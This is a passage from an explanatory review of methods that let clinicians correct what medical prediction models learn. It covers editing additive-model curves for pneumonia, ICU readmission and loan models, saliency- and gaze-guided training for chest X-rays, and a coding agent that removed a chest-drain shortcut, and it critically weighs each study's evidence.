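Removing asthma from the data and retraining the model would be worse than editing its score. The pneumonia records also include wheezing, which is common in asthma. Suppose half of the wheezing patients had asthma and nobody else did. A model trained without the asthma feature would then give wheezing a score of roughly −0.1, half of asthma's −0.2, and would also lower the predicted risk of wheezing patients who don't have asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn that curves change in this way when developers add or remove related features. Caruana advises keeping the suspect feature during training, so that it absorbs as much of the bias as possible, and editing it afterwards.

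This advice is sound, but it may not remove the whole effect. The training method takes the features in turn and can divide a shared effect among them, so the scores for wheezing or chronic lung disease may already include some of it. Wang and colleagues also included ten terms for pairs of features in each model, and deleting asthma's own score doesn't change the term for any pair that contains asthma. An additive model shows all of these terms, so a physician can look for them, which isn't possible with the hidden states of a recurrent network. Comparing the edited model's predictions for otherwise similar patients with and without asthma would be a useful check.

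### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues also tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists, who used it to edit a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. Four worked in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. All seven gave it the highest rating for enjoyment, but they had volunteered through the web page of the software library the tool works with, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most data scientists.

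They disagreed about when to edit a model. One thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Another found the tool useful for obvious errors but worried that people could add any relationship they liked. Two others, including one who works with physicians, found editing natural because they already revised their models with experts.

In one curve, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell after 8%. The researchers suggested raising the score for people with very little debt. Five participants thought the original pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway. One wanted a curve that moved in only one direction and expected other features to capture experience with credit, and the other didn't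 want the model to give people a lower score for having no debt. A third kept the pattern but smoothed out its small bumps, and a fourth was uncomfortable raising the score without asking a finance expert.

These people largely agreed on why the pattern existed but disagreed on whether to change it. Physicians could easily disagree about the asthma curve in the same way, since one might want a model that predicts deaths accurately and another might want one that never discourages admission. They would need to agree on the model's purpose before they could agree on an edit.

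### Removing 18 of 85 curves in Münster

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) report a more systematic inspection in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. Their additive model predicts whether a patient leaving intensive care will return or die within three days. The study used records of 15,589 stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany, 5.7% of which were followed by return or death within that time.

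Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected 85 functions, drawn as 80 curves for single features and five heat maps for pairs of features. They checked for four problems they had agreed on beforehand. They couldn't interpret 17 of the functions, 13 contradicted medical knowledge, eight reflected how the hospital had collected its data, and none encoded unfair differences in care. Some had more than one problem. In all, 33 had at least one, and the team removed 18 of those. The inspection took four hours, or about three minutes per function.

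The physicians' clearest success was with five curves for partial thromboplastin time, a blood-clotting test. They noticed that the hospital had changed its measurement method in 2019, so what the model had learned from earlier patients no longer applied. A developer without local knowledge could easily have missed this distribution shift.

Hegselmann and colleagues write that the inspection improved performance on held-out patients. That would suggest better generalisation, but their own figures suggest a different reason for the improvement. Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is much like the average precision used to test RetainEX.

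| Model | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80 single-feature curves | 0.681 ± 0.026 | 0.130 ± 0.021 |
| With five pairs added | 0.646 ± 0.010 | 0.113 ± 0.018 |
| After the inspection, 67 curves | 0.680 ± 0.025 | 0.119 ± 0.020 |

Adding the five pairs had made the model worse, and the physicians removed them all because they couldn't interpret them. That alone should have brought AUROC back to about 0.681, so removing the other 13 curves seems to have had no benefit on these measures. It may have done slight harm, although the differences are well within the reported spreads. It is still encouraging that the physicians could discard 13 curves they distrusted without losing much accuracy.

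Such judgements were also hard to apply consistently. Most of the functions showed at least a hint of a problem, so the team excluded only those with a clear problem that affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues call this rule vague and expect that other teams would often decide differently. The physicians tended to invent explanations for odd shapes without clear evidence. When they understood a curve less well, they relied more on the model to have found something useful, which is worrying because those curves most need scrutiny.

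The model reached an AUROC of 0.760 on American records, but the researchers had first retrained it on American data. The result shows that this type of model can work at another hospital, but it doesn't show that the Münster physicians' decisions would also work there.

### Testing an edited model on patients

Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital and monitor its performance over time. They don't seem to have published results from that study, and their paper doesn't include the model's accuracy or number of alarms after the edits. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that hospitals should document how often a model raises false alarms, misses cases or makes a difference, as they would for a new drug. Those figures would be more useful for the edited sepsis model than another AUROC.

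Other work on child sepsis offers some examples for such a study to follow. *Derivation and Validation of Predictive Models for Early Pediatric Sepsis* used data from emergency visits at five health systems and tested its models on later years. The models predict sepsis itself within 48 hours, so the label doesn't rely on doctors' treatment decisions. However, the study measures only how well the models predict.

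A hospital could estimate the effect on patients by comparing those just above the alarm threshold with those just below it, who should be similar apart from the care they receive. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends this method to models that change over time. In one simulation, the developers removed race and gender from a model, and the method estimated a treatment effect of 0.128 when the true effect was 0.090. The 95% confidence interval, 0.034 to 0.221, included the true value but was wide. The method applies only to patients near the threshold, so a hospital couldn't use it to check whether an edit was safe for a child whose score was far below it.

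A randomised trial would be more convincing. CU Anschutz's *3 Qs for QI* describes one at four emergency departments in Colorado, which measured how a model for predicting septic shock in children affected treatment and outcomes. A trial of GAM Changer's sepsis edits would need to compare the edited model with the original, because a comparison with ordinary care could show that the model helps children but not whether the physicians' changes made it safer.

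## Chest X-ray models trained on regions that radiologists mark

A radiologist can outline the part of a chest X-ray that shows disease, and developers can train a model to rely on that part. An image model has no curves for a physician to redraw, as an additive model does for age. Age means the same thing in every patient, but the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in another. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these models, also has 50,176 inputs.

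Researchers train chest X-ray models on regions that radiologists mark, hoping that the models will ignore shortcuts elsewhere in the image, such as the lettering that a hospital prints in a corner. This fails if a model keeps using the background after its saliency map has stopped showing it, or if the shortcut lies inside the marked region.

### From an outline to a penalty

Developers turn the outline into a mask, a grid with a one for every pixel inside it and a zero for every pixel outside. The loss of Ross and colleagues uses the reverse, $A$, with a one for every pixel that should not matter. For one image, and leaving out a standard penalty on large parameters, it is

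$$L_{pred} + \lambda \sum_d \left( A_d \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_k \right)^2,$$

where $x_d$ is the brightness of pixel $d$ and $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the background because experts' marks can be imprecise. A model can still use a pixel outside the outline if it helps enough.

Radiologists don't have to mark every image. In one experiment with tiny artificial images, two rules predicted the class, and the network always learned the same one. Penalising the network for relying on the pixels used by that rule made it switch to the other. This required marks on about 5% of the images, or on only 50 images (0.2%) when every training batch included some marked images.

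With two classes, let $p$ be the predicted probability of disease and $z$ the score that the model converts into that probability. Because the penalty sums over the classes, the bracket equals $A_d(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x_d$. The penalty is therefore zero when the model is undecided, at $p = 0.5$, however much the score depends on the background. This probably matters little in practice, since networks soon become confident about most of their training images.

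Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalise the gap between the scores for disease ($z_1$) and for health ($z_0$) instead:

$$L_{pred} + \lambda \left\| \frac{\partial |z_1 - z_0|}{\partial x} \odot (1 - M) \right\|_2$$

Here $M$ is the mask. A background feature that raises both scores equally doesn't affect the decision, so this penalty doesn't reduce it. The penalty also applies when the model is undecided.

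Simpson and colleagues were worried about hospital-specific artefacts, but they tested GradMask on images from the same collections they had trained on. Each task had only 64 or 128 training images. AUROC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for the liver, from 0.864 to 0.877 for the heart and from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. Judging by the spread over 20 runs, the loss on brain tumours is the clearest of the four changes, although Simpson and colleagues summarise the results as an improvement of 1% to 4%.

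Both penalties act on gradients, which describe only very small changes to a pixel. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, introduced a method called ActDiff that changes the whole background at once:

1. It copies a training image and shuffles the pixels outside the outline at random.
2. It passes both versions through the network and records the internal response $o$, a list of numbers near the end of the network from which the prediction follows.
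3. It adds $\lambda \, \| o(x_{scrambled}) - o(x) \|_2$ to the prediction loss.

Shuffling destroys any lettering in the corner. If the model responds to the lettering, its responses to the original and shuffled X-rays differ, and ActDiff penalizes the difference. However, shuffling doesn't change the background's overall brightness. If one hospital's X-rays are darker than another's, the shuffled copies are just as dark, so ActDiff doesn't stop the model from using brightness.

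Viviano and colleagues also tried masked training, which needs no penalty. The network trains only on scrambled copies and then classifies whole images. In an adversarial version of ActDiff, a second network is trained to distinguish the main network's responses to scrambled images from its responses to whole ones, while the main network is trained to prevent this.

### Crosses, hospitals and camera views

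Viviano and colleagues initially assumed that a model with a better saliency map would do better on new data. They tested this on three tasks in which a shortcut predicted the correct label in training but the wrong one in the new data.

In the artificial task, the network had to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. Every training image had a small box in a bottom corner, on the left for one cross and on the right for two. In the test images, the sides were swapped. An ordinary network learned to rely on the box and got an AUROC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of images the wrong way round. ActDiff, the adversarial method and masked training all solved the task. The two gradient penalties stopped the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached full accuracy. Across all runs, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses did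 better on the test images.

The next task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 5,542 training images, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 10% from the NIH. These proportions were reversed in the test images. For the mask, the researchers used a circle instead of a radiologist's outline of the heart. The circle cut off the edges of the image, where they had seen differences between the hospitals.

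In the pneumonia task, the shortcut was the camera view. X-rays can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back, which is usual for patients too ill to stand. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia had one view, and in the test data, 90% had the other. The masks were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the pneumonia.

A model that recognised only the hospital or the view would score 0.90 on images like its training set and 0.10 on the test. When the data had no such shortcut, models trained in the ordinary way scored 0.93 for enlarged hearts and 0.76 for pneumonia.

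Viviano and colleagues measured how much each map overlapped with the mask. They selected the map's strongest pixels, as many as the mask contained, and divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in at least one of them. The table gives averages over ten runs, using maps made with integrated gradients.

| Training method | Hospital shift: AUROC | Hospital shift: map overlap | View shift: AUROC | View shift: map overlap |
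|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.20 ± 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 ± 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.56 ± 0.16 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 ± 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 ± 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.62 ± 0.10 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.21 ± 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the hospital task, ActDiff greatly improved the maps but recovered only 0.03 of the 0.23 in accuracy lost to the shift, a gain that could be due to chance. Masked training recovered 0.07, the most of any method, but its maps were much worse than ActDiff's.

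In the view task, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the radiologists' boxes. Overlap also fell under two other ways of calculating the maps. GradMask had the best maps under one of those two (0.17, against 0.10 for ordinary training). Its predictions were no better than guessing, but that was still a big improvement on 0.20, so both its maps and its predictions improved.

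The overlap figures for the two tasks are not comparable, because random pixels overlap more with a large mask than with a small one. Random pixels score 0.33 if the mask covers half the image and 0.05 if it covers a tenth. Some of the pneumonia maps may therefore have matched the boxes only about as well as random pixels would.

The results are weak evidence about how well Ross and colleagues' loss works. In both shifted tasks, the search selected a $\lambda$ of 0.0001, the smallest value available, so the penalty was almost switched off. The largest value in the search was 10, while Ross and colleagues used 1,000 in most of their experiments. The scales are not directly comparable because the networks and images differ, but the search may not have included a useful value.

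### Why the maps stopped predicting accuracy

In the artificial images, the shortcut was in a corner and the crosses were elsewhere, so any network that stopped using the corner also stopped using the shortcut. In real X-rays, a hospital's scanners and image processing affect contrast and texture everywhere, including over the heart, and the camera view changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look. A map that highlights the heart is therefore equally consistent with a model that measures the heart's size and one that recognises the hospital's contrast in that region. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalisation may not always have a location, in which case no outline can exclude it.

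They also point out that their methods don't control what a network does inside the mask. It may learn to detect a texture there that also occurs outside, and then respond to both when given whole images. This would explain why maps still highlighted the background after training had discouraged its use. The effect is clearest with masked training, where maps of the artificial images still highlighted the box even though the network had never been trained on an intact box and classified the images correctly.

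The area outside a box may also be useful to a good model. Radiologists often compare a suspicious area with the same area of the other lung, which a box around the pneumonia leaves out. A model that used the same comparison would get a low overlap score, even though the comparison is sensible.

Saliency maps gave some indication of shortcuts in these experiments. Ordinary models trained with a shortcut had less overlap than those trained without one (0.33 against 0.42 in the hospital task and 0.05 against 0.10 in the view task), and their average maps showed more reliance on the shoulders. A suspicious map can therefore be a reasonable prompt to investigate. But the experiments undermine the inference that a model has improved because its map has. Viviano and colleagues go a little further and write that they "now doubt the validity of using saliency maps" to diagnose overfitting.

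The researchers used small datasets and large, deliberate shifts, and all their real images were chest X-rays. They say that others should test more settings before concluding that no link exists. Methods that don't use masks might also show a stronger link.

### What the penalties cost, and who chooses their strength

A penalty can hurt performance when the training data contain no shortcut for it to correct. In the version of the heart task without a link between hospital and disease, ActDiff's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training, 0.94 for GradMask and 0.90 for masked training. In the corresponding pneumonia task, AUROC was 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for masked training, compared with 0.76 for ordinary training.

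Masked training may have failed on pneumonia because only images with pneumonia have boxes. Unless the researchers scrambled healthy images in a matching way, the model could have predicted the label in training from the pattern of scrambling, which was absent in the test.

ActDiff's score fell to 0.63 because of tuning, and it returned to 0.93 when Viviano and colleagues allowed a $\lambda$ close to zero. For pneumonia, the score stayed at 0.61 even with this change. They suspect that because the boxes are small, even a tiny penalty has a strong effect.

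That explanation is hard to accept, and the same extra search casts doubt on ActDiff's best result. In the view task, a $\lambda$ of about $10^{-12}$ gave an AUROC of 0.71, slightly better than the 0.68 in the table. At that setting, the difference between the two responses would have to be about a trillion times the prediction loss to have a comparable effect, so something else in the procedure probably caused the gain. For example, the learning rate was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training. Passing scrambled images through the network may also have an effect, because this type of network keeps running averages of what it processes. ActDiff still shows that a model can do fairly well under a shift while its map misses the radiologists' boxes, but it is much weaker evidence that penalising the background made the model do well.

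All these results also depended on validation images that a hospital may not have. Viviano and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and when to stop training using images in which the shortcut was reversed. In a further experiment, they fixed $\lambda$ at 1 and used validation images with the same shortcut as the training set, as a hospital would get by setting aside images from some of its own patients.

| Training method | Hospital: validation | Hospital: test | View: validation | View: test |
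|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |

ActDiff's advantage in the view task disappeared, although $\lambda$ had only changed from 1.6 to 1. In the hospital task, masked training and GradMask still helped. Masked training did best there despite having the worst validation scores, so a developer who saw only those scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

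Viviano and colleagues sensibly recommend choosing the settings on images from a different environment, and note that developers don't need to know in advance how it differs. A hospital that has a radiologist's outlines therefore still needs outside data to find out whether the outlines have helped.

### Newer methods with better maps

Later methods produce maps that agree much better with radiologists. *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) addresses X-rays that show several abnormalities at once. Its method makes a separate map for each abnormality and compares it only with the boxes for that abnormality. If a patient has both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, the model therefore gets no credit for highlighting the fluid when it predicts the enlarged heart.

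The maps come from Grad-CAM, which takes a coarse grid of features from near the end of a network, weights each feature by how strongly it affects the score for one disease, and adds them up. The method keeps only the parts of the map that are at least half as strong as its peak, and the penalty is the share of what remains that falls outside the boxes. The map doesn't have to fill a box, because boxes also contain healthy tissue.

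Faruqui and Dubey used 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which radiologists drew boxes for 14 abnormalities. The table compares four networks before and after training with the penalty at full strength. Micro-F1 is the F1 score with all abnormalities pooled.

| Network | Share of map inside the boxes | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
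| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The penalty greatly improved the maps but hardly changed the predictions. The largest change in micro-F1 was 0.037, which is no bigger than some of the differences between penalty strengths for a single network, and Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once. A tenth of the full penalty produced most of the improvement in the maps.

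The networks may now use the right regions and have lost nothing by giving up the rest, or they may use much the same evidence as before. The second is possible because each cell of a Grad-CAM grid combines information from a much wider part of the image than the cell covers. A network can therefore move information about the background into cells inside the box, where the penalty doesn't apply. Hiding everything outside the boxes and checking whether the predictions change would help to distinguish the two explanations.

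Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that better agreement doesn't establish what causes a prediction, and that they used Grad-CAM both to train the models and to score them. They tested the models on images from the same collection as the training images, and measured agreement and ordinary accuracy but not performance under distribution shift.

In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) combine radiologists' marks with a rule that the attention maps for different diseases should differ. The rule itself needs no marks. They trained on part of ChestXDet, a collection of 3,578 X-rays, to detect four conditions. The combined method reached an AUROC of 0.893, compared with 0.881 for the model they started from.

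In their own comparison, the radiologists' marks seem to have contributed little to this gain. The rule alone also reached 0.893, and the marks alone reached 0.884. The combination had a slightly higher F1 than the rule alone (69.4% against 67.6%), but the spreads were 1.9 and 1.2 points. When Shu and colleagues added random noise to the test images to test robustness, the curves for the rule alone and for the combination almost coincided. Noise is only one kind of distribution shift, and a model that is robust to it may still depend on a hospital's image contrast or on a camera view.

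Radiologists' marks may help more when there are very few training images. Wang, Uddin and Santosh (2026), in *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis*, report accuracies of 92% on brain scans, 76% on VinDr-CXR and 62% on X-rays of Covid patients, each higher than for the same kind of model trained without the marks. They also select training images for which the model's prediction is uncertain or its map differs from the marks. With 680 images chosen this way, accuracy was 76%, compared with 57% when images were chosen at random.

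The difference is large, but the selection doesn't save radiologists any work, because the method can only find disagreements on images that already have marks. The method also worked on breast ultrasound, which supports using it for other kinds of image but doesn't test whether a trained model works at a new hospital.

Wang and colleagues describe Doctor-in-the-Loop, a 2025 system trained in a similar way on regions that radiologists marked on CT scans of non-small-cell lung cancer. They cite it as an example of how such training can bring a model's attention closer to the marked regions and increase clinicians' trust. A model could have both benefits without making fewer mistakes on patients from elsewhere.

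### Training on where radiologists look

Drawing outlines takes time, while an eye tracker can record a radiologist's gaze during normal work. But gaze marks a region less precisely than an outline does, and radiologists don't all look at the same places.

Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes*, compared five radiologists who each read the same 41 chest X-rays. The paths of their gaze had an average correlation of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, so one radiologist's gaze position accounts for about a third of the variation in another's. When the researchers turned the main clusters of each radiologist's gaze into smooth maps, the maps were on average more than 90% similar.

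The second figure is less impressive than it looks because smooth patches overlap even when their centres differ. Two round, bell-shaped patches that each have a spread of 5 cm still have a similarity of 0.91 when their centres are 3 cm apart. On a chest X-ray, 3 cm can be the distance between a small tumour and healthy lung. The five radiologists clearly agreed that the lungs and heart deserve most of the attention, but a model probably doesn't need eye-tracking data to learn that.

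Radiologists also look at things they don't treat as evidence of disease. They look at healthy areas for comparison and check others to rule problems out. Lee and colleagues describe a standard routine that includes looking for tubes, wires and other foreign material. A model trained on this gaze will learn to attend to a chest drain, which is right for describing the image but could be harmful for predicting a collapsed lung. An outline of the disease can exclude the drain if the drain is far enough away.

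Lee and colleagues used more than 30,000 frames of gaze data to train GazeX, which writes reports and answers questions about chest X-rays. The centres of its predicted gaze correlated with the radiologists' at about 0.63, compared with 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically for a general model they trained on boxes around the same gaze clusters. Removing any of the three gaze-related parts of GazeX made its reports less accurate on MIMIC-CXR, a large American collection.

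Lee and colleagues also tested GazeX on IU X-ray, a collection it had not trained on, and it achieved the best score yet reported there for clinical accuracy. Most of these methods have weaker evidence of how they perform on data that differs from their training data. But the test compared GazeX with other research groups' models, which differ from it in many ways besides the use of gaze. They have not yet measured whether GazeX changes how often radiologists miss a finding or raise a false alarm.

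CoGaze needs far less gaze data. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, trained the model on 240,422 X-rays, of which only 1,711 (0.7%) had gaze recordings. Adding the gaze loss to a basic version of the model raised the F1 score for findings in its reports from 0.507 to 0.522. In the full model, the score rose steadily with the amount of gaze data, from 0.489 with 18 recordings to 0.525 with all of them. The full model with 18 recordings scored lower than the basic version with none, so a small amount of gaze data is either useless or harmful.

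These comparisons all used MIMIC-CXR, the source of the training images. CoGaze also did very well on other collections, with an AUROC of 0.947 for tuberculosis on X-rays from Shenzhen without training on them. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of representing gaze on several of these collections, but they didn't compare the same model with and without gaze there, so the results don't show how much gaze helped CoGaze generalise.

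The gain looks larger in a smaller study. In *Eyes on the Image*, Riju, Anwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recognise eight labels, such as pneumonia and support devices, using 2,877 X-rays with gaze recordings. AUROC was 0.822 without gaze, 0.834 with gaze as an extra input during training, and 0.857 when training also rewarded the model for matching its attention to the radiologist's. The finished model needs only the X-ray. The version that scored 0.857 also had other additions, including a loss that matched images to the radiologists' spoken descriptions, so gaze may not account for the whole improvement.

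Training on gaze raised the correlation between the model's attention and the radiologists' gaze from 0.225 to only 0.306. In *CheXthought*, training on gaze did not bring the model's attention maps closer to the radiologists' gaze. Riju and colleagues tested their model on 400 X-rays from the centre that supplied its training data, and they acknowledge that it needs broader testing.

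## Correcting the explanation or correcting the training data

Developers can use a radiologist's outline to penalise a model's saliency map or to alter the training images. Dembinsky and colleagues tested both methods with the same annotations on images in which they had planted shortcuts. Altering the images had more effect on what the models relied on, while penalising the saliency maps did more to improve the explanations. Results on real medical images are more mixed.

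### Planted shortcuts in pictures of clothing

Each image in the benchmark shows a piece of clothing pasted onto a small photograph, and the task is to identify which of ten kinds it is. The researchers planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the kind of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the main test it matched 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten kinds. The exact outline of the clothing served as the expert mark.

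They trained networks with one of four extra losses:

- Invariance calculates a gradient saliency map, scales its values to add up to one, and penalises the share that falls outside the outline.
- Alignment penalises differences in shape between the map and the outline.
- Sufficiency replaces everything outside the outline with a plain background and trains the model to recognise the clothing in the altered image.
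- Uncertainty covers the clothing and trains the model to give all ten answers the same probability.

When the shortcut no longer predicted the label, the losses that alter the image raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the losses that constrain the explanation raised it by at most 1.6. The Sufficiency loss helped most clearly, mostly where a square or a background had been a strong shortcut, and the Uncertainty loss rarely helped. No loss made a notable difference on images without a shortcut.

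These gains are probably slightly overstated. For each loss, Dembinsky and colleagues tried five strengths and reported the one that did best on the test images with a random shortcut. Like Viviano and colleagues, they therefore relied on images that a hospital may not have. Picking the best of five also inflates small gains, so the real gain may be smaller than 1.6 points. The comparison between the losses is still fair, because all four were tuned the same way.

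The constrained explanations agreed much better with the marks, with up to 14 points more of the map inside the outline on average. The improvement was clearest in maps calculated from gradients, like the one used in training, and was weaker and less consistent in maps made by hiding parts of the image.

To see what the models relied on, the researchers tested them on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone. Foreground preference is accuracy on the clothing minus accuracy on the shortcut. A model that gets 70% right from the clothing and 90% right from the shortcut has a preference of −20 points. Sufficiency raised this measure most reliably, but it had an advantage because its training images, like the test images, showed clothing on a plain background. The accuracy results are better evidence because they come from complete images.

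Fidelity did not rise and fall with accuracy or plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues tested it by removing pixels, as Fan and colleagues did with features in hospital records, and recording how soon the prediction changed. With the strongest background shortcut, Sufficiency improved accuracy and foreground preference, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. Fidelity also fell when they combined all four losses against the strongest corner square. They suggest that in this case training had shifted the explanation towards the clothing more than it had shifted the model.

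The fidelity score may also contribute, because it gives most weight to the first few removals. A model that relies on one small square changes its answer as soon as that square is removed, while a model that uses a whole coat may still recognise it without a sleeve. A better model could therefore get a lower score.

### When constraining an explanation works

The weak results for Invariance may partly reflect how it measures the explanation. Suppose a model's sensitivity adds up to 8 outside the outline and 2 inside, so 80% of it is outside. If training raises the sensitivity inside to 32, the share outside drops to 20%, even though the model is as sensitive to the background as before. The loss function used by Ross and colleagues avoids this problem because it penalises the size of the background gradients rather than their share.

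That loss can work very well against a simple shortcut. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six correction methods on pictures of clothing with a square in the corner that gave away the label. Without correction, the network scored 58.3% on test images where the square didn't help. The loss of Ross and colleagues raised this to 89.4%, and adding altered copies of the images to the training data raised it to 87.7%. A network that had never seen the squares scored 89.1%, so both corrections removed almost all the harm.

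A gradient penalty is less dependable when the model is more complicated, because it applies only at the training images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two features, with the shortcut plotted on the vertical axis. The penalty made the boundary between the classes nearly vertical at every training point, as intended, but the boundary curved between those points. Changing only the shortcut feature could therefore still change the prediction. Making the boundary straight required strong smoothing of the whole model, which can reduce accuracy.

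Their alternative is to change the irrelevant features during training and penalise the model if its prediction becomes wrong. This has a weakness too, because a model can average out random noise. In a linear example, $D$ irrelevant features each give the answer exactly, and one relevant feature gives it with a variance of $1/K$. After training with noise on the irrelevant features, their combined weight is

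$$\frac{D}{D+K}.$$

With $K = 100$, that is 50% for 100 irrelevant features and 99% for 10,000. The background of an X-ray can have 10,000 pixels. Sufficiency blanks out the background, so there is nothing to average. Heo, Piratla and colleagues got their best results by combining altered images with a gradient penalty, which suggests that developers can use both.

### A tint that covers the clothing too

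Sufficiency helped much less against the tint. It blanks out the background but keeps the clothing, which has the same tint. If most shirts in the training data are reddish, red is still associated with shirts after the background is removed. Viviano and colleagues had a similar problem with differences in contrast between hospitals.

Developers could instead tint copies of each image at random, so that colour no longer predicts the label. They could do this without an outline, but someone would first have to realise that colour is the problem.

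The benchmark doesn't measure how common each kind of shortcut is in medicine. It also makes masking look easier than it would be in a hospital, because its outlines are exact and nothing outside them is relevant to the task. In a chest X-ray, the other lung is relevant, and a drain may run through the region that a radiologist would outline. Dembinsky and colleagues call for tests on natural shortcuts, especially in medical imaging.

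### A clinician names the chest drain

A radiologist would need a long time to mark every drain in a large collection. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker approach, in which clinicians say what they want in ordinary language and a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, develops the model. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6.

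For a model that detects collapsed lungs, a clinician pointed out that drains could be a shortcut and asked the agent to reduce the model's dependence on them. The training images, from the NIH collection, had no drain labels. The agent proposed training a separate drain detector on a smaller public dataset, and the clinician agreed. The correction then worked as follows:

1. The detector labelled each image as having a drain or not. On held-out images it found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time.
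2. The agent balanced the training sample across patients with and without a collapsed lung and with and without a drain. If all four groups are equally common, a drain no longer predicts the label.
3. It added a second network that tries to detect the drain from the main network's internal features. Training adjusts the main network to make this harder, which removes information about drains from those features.
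4. It also blended pairs of images and made the labels slightly less certain, two general techniques against overfitting.

The clinician identified the drain, and the agent used that information to change the training data and the features the model could learn, without constraining a saliency map.

AUROC on images without drains improved in every cohort. The table gives the three for which the main text reports figures.

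| Cohort | Images in cohort | Without the drain correction | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 2,201 | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 18,000 | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 1,196 | 0.701 | 0.898 |

These are large gains for the patients who most need the model. The SIIM-ACR images originally came from the NIH collection, so the other two cohorts are better tests of how the model performs elsewhere. The detector labelled the drains in all the cohorts, and nobody checked its labels by hand. If it missed some drains, the supposedly drain-free group would include patients whom the uncorrected model could recognise by their drains, which would probably make the improvement look smaller than it was.

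On the NIH test images, a measure of how closely predictions tracked the presence of drains fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains played no role. The share of missed cases that occurred on images without drains fell from 84% to 32%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the clinician's knowledge. Blending images and softening labels can improve a model's performance on new data whether or not drains are a problem, and the main text doesn't report what each step contributed. A model trained with only those two techniques would have been a useful comparison.

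Zhao and colleagues also compared the corrected model with two large pretrained ones. CLEAR, a chest X-ray model known for resisting shortcuts, had a similar AUROC on images without drains but generally depended more on drains and had a lower area under the precision-recall curve. The corrected model's advantage over MedSigLIP, a general medical imaging model, was larger. Its saliency maps also located the collapsed lung better than those of six pretrained models, including these two. The agent had worked only on the model's behaviour, but the model's explanations improved as well.

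At its default threshold, the model still misses 32% of collapsed lungs on images without drains and 45% on images with them. In the user guide, the agent says that this threshold favours specificity (avoiding false alarms) because a missed collapsed lung is more harmful than a false alarm, but that is a reason to choose a lower threshold. A clinician who delegates the programming still has to check such choices. Three of the six clinicians who gave Zhao and colleagues their views after using the system said that its models would need extensive outside testing before clinical use.

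### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

Skin images can also contain a misleading cue like the drain. In a popular collection from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), about half the images of benign lesions include a coloured patch, but no image of a cancer does. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children. A network trained on these images learns to associate the patches with benign lesions.

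Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) tried to correct this in *Interpretations are Useful* by penalising the patch's contribution. Their method follows the patch's pixels through the network and splits the final score into a part due to the patch and a part due to everything else. The explanation loss pushes the patch's part towards zero and, unlike a gradient penalty, acts on the patch as a whole.

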